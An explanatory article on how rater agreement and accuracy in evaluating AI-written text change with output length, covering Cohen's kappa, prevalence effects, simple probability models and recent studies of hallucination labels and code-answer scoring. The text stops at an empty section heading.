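# How rater agreement and accuracy change as AI output length grows

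## What agreement, accuracy and length mean when people rate AI text

In human evaluation of AI text, people judge what a language model has written, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a summary matches its article, or which of two replies is better. These people, called raters or annotators, range from online crowdworkers to physicians and doctoral students. The value of their judgments depends on agreement and accuracy. Agreement is how often independent raters give the same text the same judgment, or how close their judgments are. Accuracy is how often a judgment is correct. Both may change as the text grows from a few dozen words to many pages, but not necessarily together.

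Developers use human ratings in training and in testing. In training, raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. In testing, raters score or compare the outputs of finished systems. Researchers also usually validate LLM judges, which are language models that rate text in place of people, against human ratings, which they treat as the gold standard (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Rating Roulette*). A mistake that raters make consistently can therefore affect the model, its test results and the LLM judge. This problem is pressing for long outputs because they are now so common. About half of the 2025 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences studied long-form generation, up from around 30% in 2023 (Mei, Hsu and colleagues,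 2026, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*). AI systems also write research reports that draw together large amounts of technical literature. One such report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim can take hours (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *DeepFact*).

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It overstates their consistency because raters who label at random still match some of the time, and very often if one label is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that covers 95% of items. Two raters who each assigned it at random at that rate would match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

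Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose raters A and B read the same 100 AI answers and mark each one "error" or "no error":

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 35 | 15 | 50 |
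| A: no error | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The raters agree on 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 answers, so pₒ is 0.80. A says "error" 50% of the time and B says it 40% of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "error" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the answers and both would say "no error" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so pₑ is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the raters achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

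A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. The University of York course notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* treat only values between 0 and 1 as meaningful. A common convention labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so comparing kappas across studies is risky.

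The experiments use several measures related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa, for three or more raters, averages the share of rater pairs that match on each item and calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of available labels, so 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, regardless of how often raters chose each label. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and works with missing ratings and ordered scales. Where raters give numerical scores, some studies report the standard deviation between raters, which is how far their scores for the same text typically lie from the group's average. Zero means identical scores, and larger numbers mean less agreement. The standard deviation isn't corrected for chance, so raters who give nearly everything a 4 out of 5 will show a small deviation whether or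 not they read closely.

### Accuracy and the source of right answers

Accuracy compares a rater's judgment with a known or independently established right answer. Two completely accurate raters must agree, but the reverse does not hold. Imagine four answers. The first and third are fluent and wrong, the second is clumsy and correct, and the fourth is fluent and correct. Both raters go by the prose:

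| Answer | Truth | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | no error | no error |
| 2 | no error | error | error |
| 3 | error | no error | no error |
| 4 | no error | no error | no error |

Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. Accuracy is 25%.

As James explains, high agreement shows that raters are consistent, but oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it just as careful reading can. Tight deadlines push raters toward superficial judgments and may also inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". A rater paid a flat fee per item faces similar pressure when the items get longer. Huang and colleagues raise a related objection to benchmarks that treat agreement between experts as a proxy for correctness, because agreement cannot reveal a blind spot that the experts share.

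Low agreement can come from careless raters, vague instructions, or texts on which sensible people differ. If raters are asked which of two stories is more moving, there may be no right answer to measure accuracy against, so a study can report only agreement.

For factual questions, researchers get their right answers in three ways. One is to plant errors. Huang and colleagues took real sentences from AI research reports and altered them to introduce kinds of mistakes they had seen models make, such as a misattributed citation, a reversal of cause and effect, or a finding generalised beyond its field. Whoever plants the error only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is far easier than establishing whether an arbitrary technical claim is true. However, a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. The surrounding text may also contain errors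 that nobody planted, and a rater who catches one can lose marks for it.

Expert adjudication is the usual method when errors are natural rather than planted. Two or more qualified people judge each item separately, and then they, or a third person, settle the disagreements. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how papers on natural language processing (NLP) document their human raters, built its own reference labels this way. Covering 41 papers took staff time worth an estimated €6,300. Because adjudication starts from disagreements, it can miss a mistake that both raters make. Majority voting is cheaper, and it was the most common method (38%) among the papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues that said how they resolved disagreements. "Accuracy" measured against a panel's majority is agreement with the panel, so it deserves less weight than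 accuracy measured against planted errors.

The remaining method is to check the text against a source. A summary is faithful if the original document supports everything it says. To collect true claims, Huang and colleagues picked sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. A language model checked whether the cited work supported each sentence, and a person then confirmed it. This check gives a clear answer, but only about whether the source supports the claim. A faithful claim can still be false if the source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

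### Length as a load and length as a cue

Total length is the amount of text a rater has to read to make one judgment. As it grows, the rater has more to check and is more tempted to skim. The length gap is how much longer one of two compared answers is than the other. It acts as a cue because a rater can see which answer is longer before reading either one.

The combined length of two answers and the difference between their lengths can vary independently. A 100-word answer and a 300-word answer total 400 words and differ by 200, while two 1,000-word answers total 2,000 words and don't differ in length. If raters do badly on the second pair, reading load is a plausible reason. If they pick the longer answer in the first pair whatever it contains, reading load has little to do with it. A finding that people prefer longer answers is about the difference in length, so it doesn't show whether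 people get worse at judging long answers.

Output length also differs from source length. A 100-word summary of a novel is a short output with a long source. Anyone checking whether the summary is faithful has to consult both, so the source adds to the total length of text involved. An experiment that lengthens the source but keeps the summary the same mostly measures how hard it is to find the relevant passage.

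Studies also differ in how much text each judgment covers. In a whole-text rating, which papers often call coarse-grained, the rater gives one score or label to the entire output. In a part-by-part, or fine-grained, rating, the rater judges sentences, clauses or claims separately, and the researchers usually combine the results afterwards. Huang and colleagues, for example, label a whole sentence unsupported if any piece of it is. Applying that rule to a whole report with hundreds of claims would probably fail almost every report, while an average could hide one disastrous claim among a hundred harmless ones. Part-by-part rating can still require reading the rest of the text, because a sentence from the middle of a report may make no sense alone. Huang and colleagues therefore supply the full report as context for each claim.

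A surface cue is any feature that a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting, fluency or the number of citations. Such cues can be informative, since a longer answer may well cover more of the question. But checking the content takes longer as a text grows, while the cues stay easy to see. A rater can count the references in a 20-page report in a minute or two, but reading them could take weeks. Every rater also sees the same headings and reference list, so raters who use surface cues instead of checking will tend to rely on the same ones.

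### How often studies report agreement

Many papers that use human evaluation do not report how much the raters agreed. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long-form text, and 46% gave a value for agreement. Some of the others had a single rater, so agreement could not be calculated, but the share was only 51% even among papers that reported more than one rater. Just 17% of all the papers reported how many items the agreement calculation used. The studies tend to be small, with a median of three raters and 170 items where papers gave the numbers. Mei and colleagues do not treat every missing value as a fault, since the statistic is not very informative when raters settle their differences by discussion.

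Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran a broader survey, covering 2,667 annotation tasks on texts of all kinds from 1,603 papers. They used a language model to extract the details, after finding that it matched their adjudicated labels about as well as human annotators matched one another. They found no agreement measure for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) from 2018 to 2021, and none for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) from 2022 to 2025. Those counts include tasks with one annotator. Papers documented their procedures less fully when people were evaluating model output than when they were building datasets, which is a problem because a paper's main claim often rests on the evaluation. An older survey that Haldar and Hockenmaier cite found agreement analysis in only 18% of 135 papers. The three surveys sampled different literatures and counted differently, so the higher rates of reporting agreement in recent papers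 are at most weak evidence of improvement.

Both 2026 audits counted raters and items, but neither recorded how many words each item contained, so nobody can use their data to sort the published agreement figures by text length.

### Three patterns the evidence could show

Only experiments that varied or measured length can show how accuracy and agreement change with it. The simplest possible result is a smooth fall, in which both slip a little with each added stretch of text. Another is a collapse, in which raters cope well up to some length and then drop toward chance, perhaps because they stop reading closely. Telling the two apart takes measurements at several lengths, because a study with one short condition and one long one can show a decline but not its shape.

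The last possibility is that accuracy drops as the text grows while agreement holds steady or even rises, because the raters have come to rely on the same surface cues. Agreement alone would make this look like success. Only a study with correct answers established independently of the raters could detect the drop.

The remedy also depends on how accuracy falls. If it falls smoothly and raters make their mistakes independently, hiring more raters and pooling their judgments recovers part of the loss. If it collapses beyond a certain length, it would make sense to cut long texts into pieces shorter than that. If it falls while agreement stays high, extra raters would mostly repeat the same mistake, and the fall would not show up in the agreement statistic.

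## What simple probability predicts as a text gets longer

Measured agreement and accuracy can change as a text gets longer, even when raters judge the hundredth claim as well as the first. In simple probability models, these measures can fall smoothly or collapse, or accuracy can fall while agreement stays high. The numbers in these models are assumptions, not measurements.

### Counting claims

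Suppose a text makes n factual claims, and each has a 5% chance of being false. Two raters, working independently, check every claim. Each rater has a 60% chance of flagging a false claim and a 1% chance of flagging a true one. A rater labels the whole text "contains an error" if they flagged at least one claim, and "no error" otherwise.

The chance that a rater flags any given claim is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395, so the chance of leaving it unflagged is 0.9605. To label the text "no error", the rater has to leave all n claims unflagged, which has probability 0.9605ⁿ.

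Both raters leave a given claim unflagged with probability 0.05 × 0.4² + 0.95 × 0.99² = 0.9391, so both label the text "no error" with probability 0.9391ⁿ. They disagree when exactly one of them does so, which gives

raw agreement = 1 − 2 × (0.9605ⁿ − 0.9391ⁿ)

The chance agreement that kappa needs comes from how often each rater uses each label:

pₑ = (0.9605ⁿ)² + (1 − 0.9605ⁿ)²

For accuracy, the text has no false claims with probability 0.95ⁿ. It has none and the rater also flags nothing with probability (0.95 × 0.99)ⁿ = 0.9405ⁿ. The label is wrong if the rater flags something in an error-free text or flags nothing in a text with an error:

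label accuracy = 1 − (0.95ⁿ − 0.9405ⁿ) − (0.9605ⁿ − 0.9405ⁿ)

A stricter test is whether the rater caught every false claim. Each claim has a 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 chance of being false and missed, so the chance of catching every false claim in a text of n claims is 0.98ⁿ.

| | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain an error | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 68% | 97% |
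| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Label accuracy | 88% | 78% | 98% |
| Chance of missing no error | 90% | 67% | 13% |

The raters' skill is the same in every column. If they submitted their claim-by-claim judgments instead of one label, accuracy would be 97% and kappa 0.44 at every length. With a single label for the whole text, raw agreement and label accuracy dip and then recover as the text gets longer, while kappa keeps falling and the chance of catching every error drops to about one in eight.

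Agreement and label accuracy are both lowest at around 20 claims. At that length, many texts contain an error and many don't, and a single extra or missed flag often changes the label. By 100 claims, nearly every text contains an error and nearly every rater flags something, so the label is usually right even if the rater flagged the wrong claim.

The 98% accuracy at 100 claims is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because labelling every such text "contains an error" without reading it would score 99.4%. A rater who caught only 30% of false claims instead of 60% would still score 91%. When the rater who catches 60% labels a text "no error", that label is correct 90% of the time for a 5-claim text but only 12% of the time for a 100-claim text.

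Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, criticise ordinary accuracy for this reason. In their example, 8.3% of answers break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most answers are acceptable. Their alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, on which the first judge scores higher, 81% to 75%.

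In the claim-counting model, balanced accuracy is the average of the rater's accuracy on flawed texts and on clean texts. It is 80%, 79% and 68% at the three lengths, while always answering "contains an error" would score 50%. False alarms cause the decline. If a rater has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, the chance of flagging at least one in 100 is 63%.

### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

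As a text grows from 20 to 100 claims, raw agreement rises from 68% to 97% while kappa falls from 0.34 to 0.09. At 100 claims, each rater marks 98.2% of texts as containing an error. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 96.5% of texts, and the raters agree on 96.8%. Kappa is this 0.3-point advantage over chance divided by the 3.5 points between chance and perfect agreement.

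Kappa tends to be low when one label is much more common than the other, even if the raters are no less skilled. This is called the prevalence effect. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) plotted kappa against prevalence for raters whose ability to recognise each label stayed fixed. The effect became evident once one label applied to more than 60% of items.

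Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In their example, two vets judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but 52 of those 53 shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the shared verdicts by hand to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

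Ratings of AI text can also have high raw agreement but a kappa near zero. In *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), people checked AI-written answers to ambiguous questions. One check asked whether the "long answer" contained the short answers it was meant to combine. Raw agreement was 0.989 and Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. Those figures would result from three people each rating 60 answers, with one dissenting vote out of 180. The paper is inconsistent about this check, because it describes five annotators and elsewhere gives a kappa of 0.95. But a single dissent can push kappa below zero when every other vote is "yes". The long answers were single sentences averaging about 35 tokens (words or pieces of words), so reader fatigue doesn't explain the low kappa.

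The same thing happened with ratings of AI-generated legal summaries in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026). Raters gave identical scores for a summary's form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Kappa was about 0.9 for another measure in the study, a count that varied widely from item to item.

Researchers disagree about whether a low kappa is misleading in such cases. Park and colleagues treat their low kappa as a distortion that hides real consistency. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result, in which three LLM judges answered "false" for nearly every item in one category, but interprets the low kappa as real disagreement about which items were the exceptions.

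*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the same division among statisticians. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

Both sides are partly right, because overall agreement and kappa measure different things. The vets rarely disagreed, but their agreement on the "no" verdict, calculated separately, was only 22%. In the claim-counting model, when one rater labels a 100-claim text "no error", the other rater gives it the same label about one time in ten. If the purpose is to find the few clean reports, a low kappa is appropriate.

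Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50%. For the three lengths in the model, AC1 is 0.75, 0.36 and 0.97. Between 20 and 100 claims it rises steeply while kappa falls, although both statistics correct for chance and use the same ratings. Because the share of texts with an error grows with length, even a comparison of kappas within one study can show a trend that isn't caused by how well people read.

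### What averaging over claims does

Raters can also score each claim separately, and researchers can average the scores. This avoids giving nearly every long text the same label, and it reduces random error. If a rater's errors on different claims are independent and typically about one point, the error in the average over n claims is typically about 1/√n points, which is 0.45 points for 5 claims, 0.22 for 20 and 0.10 for 100.

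Averaging over more claims shrinks noise that differs from claim to claim, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a rater's general strictness. Someone who scores every claim half a point too low will score the text half a point too low, whether it has 5 claims or 500. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates such stable tendencies from two other sources of labelling error, the difficulty of the item and situational noise that varies between sessions.

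Suppose strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The typical error of one rater's average is then

√(0.3² + 1/n)

which is 0.54 points at 5 claims, 0.37 at 20 and 0.32 at 100. However long the text becomes, it can't fall below 0.3. Two raters who are equally lenient will also agree more and more closely as the text grows, on a score that is too high.

Strictness can change the results of an evaluation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles on 7-point scales. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe, and many summaries had scores from only one person. Their statistical model estimates how likely a summary is to receive each score rather than the one below it:

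log (P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater's severity − threshold for score k

The thresholds vary by rater to account for people who avoid the ends of the scale. A system called T5 had the best raw average for its summaries, but two systems trained on human feedback ranked above it after the adjustment.

Using more raters per text would have helped with this problem, because their different levels of strictness partly cancel. Having each rater score the same mix of systems would also have helped, because a harsh rater would then lower every system's scores equally. Adding more claims per text would not have solved it.

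### Running out of time

The rater in the claim-counting model has as much time as the text requires. Suppose instead that the rater has 10 minutes, needs 30 seconds per claim, starts at the top, and flags nothing in the part they don't reach. The time limit has no effect on texts with up to 20 claims. In longer texts, the rater checks only 20 of the n claims, so the share of false claims they catch is 0.6 × 20/n, or 12/n.

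| | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims caught | 60% | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of missing no error | 82% | 67% | 24% | 1% |
| Label accuracy | 82% | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| Raw agreement | 73% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

This is the simplest way to get something like a collapse. The share of false claims caught is flat up to 20 claims, then falls steeply, halving by 40. The fall is continuous, so the share is only slightly lower for a 21-claim text than for a 20-claim one.

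Beyond 20 claims, accuracy falls while agreement and kappa stay constant, because both raters read the same opening stretch and stop at the same place. If each rater instead picked 20 claims at random from a 100-claim text, raw agreement would be about 54% and kappa about 0.06, although each rater would still catch 12% of the false claims. So agreement on a long text partly reflects whether raters skim it in the same order.

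Raters might also speed up instead of stopping. If the chance of catching a false claim falls in proportion to the time spent on it, the result is again 12/n. But if checking a claim for less than, say, 10 seconds is useless, raters who divide their time evenly will catch nothing once a text has more than 60 claims. Real raters differ in speed and patience, so the kinks in their curves would come at different lengths, and the group's average could decline smoothly even if every individual had a sharp limit.

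The instructions affect how much time a rater needs. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), annotators checked a model's reasoning step by step and stopped at the first wrong step. In the claim-counting model without a time limit, a rater who stopped at the first flag would read an average of about 25 claims in a 100-claim text, which takes a little over 12 minutes instead of 50. A full reading would produce the same label, "contains an error". But the researchers would learn nothing about the unread claims, and some of the early stops would be false alarms.

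### When raters follow the same surface cues

A rater short of time may judge the whole text by its surface cues. A simple way to represent this is

score = a × quality + b × surface + noise

where "surface" is the strength of those cues. The score, quality and surface are all standardised, meaning that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality and surface are unrelated across texts. The noise has variance 1 − a² − b² and is independent for each rater.

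Two raters see the same text, so they share the quality and surface parts of the score but not the noise. The correlation between their scores is therefore a² + b². This measures agreement, though not on the same scale as kappa. The correlation between one rater's score and true quality, called validity, is a.

Now compare raters who mostly respond to quality with raters who mostly respond to surface. Longer texts could push raters from quality toward surface.

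| | Mostly quality (a = 0.7, b = 0.2) | Mostly surface (a = 0.4, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Validity of one rater | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Validity of the average of 10 raters | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Validity with unlimited raters | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Agreement rises by 0.12 while validity falls by 0.30. Surface features account for 0.49 of the 0.65 agreement in the second column. Adding more raters widens the gap between quality-based and surface-based ratings, because averaging removes noise, the main weakness of the quality-based raters, but keeps whatever the raters share. The average of ten surface-based raters does worse than a single quality-based rater.

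*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes the same mechanism in general terms, saying that people who use similar mental shortcuts may agree more while their judgments become less connected to the truth. There is some evidence that people take such shortcuts when they evaluate AI answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on length and the number of references, and merged several separate criteria into a few general impressions. They also kept disagreeing with one another across rounds, so relying on surface cues doesn't guarantee high agreement. In the model, b and the noise can both be large.

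### Where the assumptions fail

Independence between raters is probably the least realistic assumption, because it requires every false claim to be equally hard to catch. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that workers' mistakes become correlated when tasks vary in difficulty, even if nobody colludes. The paper calls the effect small, but its size depends on how much the difficulty varies.

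Suppose half of the false claims are obvious and a rater has a 95% chance of catching each one, while the other half are subtle and the chance is 25%. The average is still 60%, but the probability that two raters both miss a false claim rises from 16% to 28%, so the second rater catches fewer of the claims that the first one missed. Kappa for claim-by-claim judgments rises from 0.44 to 0.60, although neither rater has become more accurate.

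Statistical methods that infer the right labels from several raters can have the same weakness. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, note that the widely used Dawid–Skene model accounts for differences in how well raters recognise each label but not for differences between items. Their version adds each item's difficulty, how well the item separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

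The cost of shared mistakes is easiest to measure in LLM judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a group of m is worth if the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five, because the formula's result can't exceed 1/ρ. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of judges describes statistical information and doesn't predict how accurate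 a majority vote will be. Their correlations come from language models comparing pairs of answers and don't measure how strongly human raters' errors are correlated, but the formula applies to people as well.

The surface-cue model assumes that surface is unrelated to quality, which is doubtful because such cues can be informative. If the correlation between quality and surface is 0.3, the validity of a single rater falls from 0.76 to 0.61 in the two cases above, instead of from 0.70 to 0.40. Agreement still rises, from 0.61 to 0.82, while validity falls.

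The claim-counting model also assumes that errors are spread evenly over texts. Real errors often cluster, for example when an AI system misreads one source and builds several claims on it. Suppose half of all texts come from a system that makes no errors and the other half from one that gets 10% of claims wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%, and the raters are the same as before. Label accuracy is now 89% at 5 claims, 83% at 20 and 68% at 100, so it falls steadily instead of dipping and recovering as it did before. Half of the 100-claim texts are now error-free, and the raters wrongly flag something in most of them.

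Finally, the probability model assumes a 5% error rate at every length, though there is evidence that AI models make proportionally more errors in longer answers. A higher error rate in long texts makes the label "contains an error" correct more often, so raters could appear more accurate without getting better at finding errors.

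## Factual labels on short answers grouped by length

Agreement on real labels of short answers falls as the answers get longer, much more clearly for LLM judges than for people. The best evidence comes from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), which uses 300 questions from the public datasets TriviaQA (ordinary trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, producing 900 answers. One person labelled all 900, and a second independently labelled 300 of them.

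"Long" here means a paragraph. The limit was 96 tokens for Llama and 128 for the other two models, or roughly 70 and 95 English words. It cut off 258 of the 900 answers.

### Why one false detail condemns an answer

The annotators started from the dataset's short reference answer and looked up anything it didn't settle on Wikipedia or the wider web. They then applied this rule:

label = "hallucinated" if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and false

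An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains a false claim, and every other answer passes. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as hallucinated because the date is wrong, even though Paris is the right answer. "I am not sure" passes because it contains no false claim. True details that are missing from the reference also pass.

The rule is strict because it covers everything the reader is told, and a false date can do harm even when the main answer is correct. But under such a rule, the claim-counting model predicts that agreement will fall somewhat as answers grow from one claim to a dozen, no matter how carefully people read.

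Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly how extra detail affects an LLM judge. They used a language model to cut 138 answers that both people had passed down to the core answer, without rewording it. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini then judged both versions under a harsher rule, which counts any claim missing from the reference as a hallucination. It wrongly flagged 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones. This is weak evidence about how carefully a judge reads, because under the harsher rule even true elaboration can count as a hallucination. But it is the only comparison in the study that changed the length while keeping the question and the core answer the same.

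### Agreement on longer answers

The two annotators gave the same label to 271 of the 300 answers they both labeled (90%, kappa 0.81). The LLM judges that agreed best with the first annotator were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, using a prompt that contained essentially the same rule. These three judges disagreed with that annotator on 4–5% of answers of at most 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed only slightly more often on cut-off answers (20–23%), so missing endings are probably not the main cause of the disagreement. For all seven LLM judges, disagreement rose with each step up in length.

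The second annotator's agreement with the first fell much less. The table gives kappa with the first annotator, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 (0.73–0.91) | 0.75 (0.61–0.86) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) | 0.58 (0.47–0.69) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) | 0.53 (0.41–0.64) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 (0.73–0.84) | 0.56 (0.44–0.67) |

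The two human intervals overlap heavily. Only 87 of the cut-off answers had labels from both people, so chance could easily explain the difference.

A disagreement between a judge and the first annotator doesn't show which of them was wrong. If the first annotator had become careless on longer answers, the second should also have disagreed with the first more often, unless both overlooked the same errors. Agreement between the annotators fell only slightly, which suggests that the judges' own mistakes caused most of the decline in their agreement with the first annotator. The judges may have made more mistakes because their prompt supplied only the short reference, while the annotators could search for a doubtful date. However, the study treated the first annotator's labels as correct and never resolved the disagreements, so all of these results measure agreement, not accuracy.

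### Length or question type?

TruthfulQA supplied 192 of the 258 cut-off answers (74%) and had the lowest agreement between the two raters, with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for TriviaQA and 0.83 for HotpotQA. The lower agreement isn't surprising, because a question like "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?" tends to produce a paragraph of general advice, and people can reasonably differ about whether a general remark is a specific false claim.

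By a rough calculation, question type could account for the whole difference in human agreement between complete and cut-off answers. The two people disagreed on 9% of TriviaQA answers, 6% of HotpotQA answers and 14% of TruthfulQA answers. If those rates and each dataset's share of hallucinated answers were the same for complete and cut-off answers, the different mix of questions would still produce a kappa of about 0.83 for complete answers and 0.73 for cut-off ones. The observed values were 0.83 and 0.75.

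But people may instead have agreed less on TruthfulQA because its answers were long, as about two-thirds of them hit the length limit. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

Question type explains less of the gap for GPT-5-mini. The same calculation, based on the mix of questions, predicts disagreement with the annotator on about 13% of complete answers and 17% of cut-off ones. The actual rates were about 10% and at least 20%, so question type explains less than half of the gap. The rest comes from length or from something that varies with length within each dataset.

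One such factor is the model that wrote the answer. Mistral and Gemma answered the same questions under the same length limit. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, Mistral hit the limit 38 times in 201 answers and Gemma 14 times. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the annotator on Mistral's answers was 0.60 for TriviaQA and 0.56 for HotpotQA, compared with 0.82 and 0.71 on Gemma's, which fits the idea that longer answers are harder to label. But on TruthfulQA, Mistral hit the limit less often than Gemma (48 times in 99 answers, compared with 69), and its kappa was still lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.66. Something other than length must make Mistral's answers harder to judge. This difference between models also affects the results for the longest complete answers, because Llama had a lower limit and so every answer over 96 tokens came from Mistral or Gemma.

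### Why scores for longer answers about code agree so well

Agreement looks much better in a study with considerably longer answers. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREPOQA*, built a system that answers developers' questions about large collections of code. To check their LLM judges, they had three human experts and three LLMs score 360 answers, which six systems had written to 60 questions. The raters gave each answer up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, for a total out of 100. The researchers averaged the scores within each panel and compared the averages by answer length:

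| Answer length | Share of answers | Correlation between panels | Average LLM score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 54% | 0.983 | −4.9 |
| 100–300 words | 15% | 0.985 | −1.2 |
| Over 300 words | 31% | 0.919 | −3.1 |

The correlation stays above 0.9 even for answers several times longer than any in the hallucination study. Still, the drop in the last group is bigger than it looks. The share of the variation in one panel's scores that the other panel's scores can't account for (one minus the squared correlation) rises from about 3% for answers under 100 words to 16% for answers over 300. Both studies found weaker agreement on their longest answers, but their levels of agreement were very different.

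The type of label is one reason. Suppose a 300-word answer is correct except for one misnamed function, which only one of two raters notices. They might score it 78 and 80 on a 100-point scale, but they would give it opposite labels under the "any factual error" rule. When Peng and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts on which of two systems was better, or whether they tied, the human and LLM panels agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The correlation between the panels across all the answers was 0.97, which looks far more impressive even though the raters and answers were the same.

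Correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of s, and each panel makes independent errors with a standard deviation of e, then

correlation = s² / (s² + e²)

With errors of 5 points, the correlation is 0.94 if quality varies by 20 points and 0.80 if it varies by 10, even though the panels are equally precise in both cases. Competing systems in the code study typically differed by about 25 points, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A narrower spread of quality among the longest answers could also explain some of the drop from 0.98 to 0.92, even if raters were just as careful.

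The clarity scores may show the same effect. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for correctness but only 0.32 for clarity. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that clarity is inherently hard to rate. But in their main results with the same underlying model, the systems' average clarity scores ranged only from 14.6 to 16.8, while correctness ranged from 7.8 to 12.2. If nearly all answers are about equally clear, small differences in raters' taste make up most of the remaining variation.

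Averaging ratings across a panel also raised agreement. The average rank correlation was 0.76 between two individual experts, 0.83 between one expert and one LLM, and 0.94 between the two panel averages. The correlations by length all use panel averages, so they overstate how well a single rater would do on a long answer. The study reports agreement among the experts only for all lengths combined, so it can't show whether experts agreed less with one another on long answers.

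The LLM judges also had an easier task because their prompt included a full reference answer and an instruction to compare the two texts point by point. In the hallucination study, the reference was often just a name, which couldn't be used to check other details, such as a doubtful date later in the answer.

### Longer answers contain proportionally more errors

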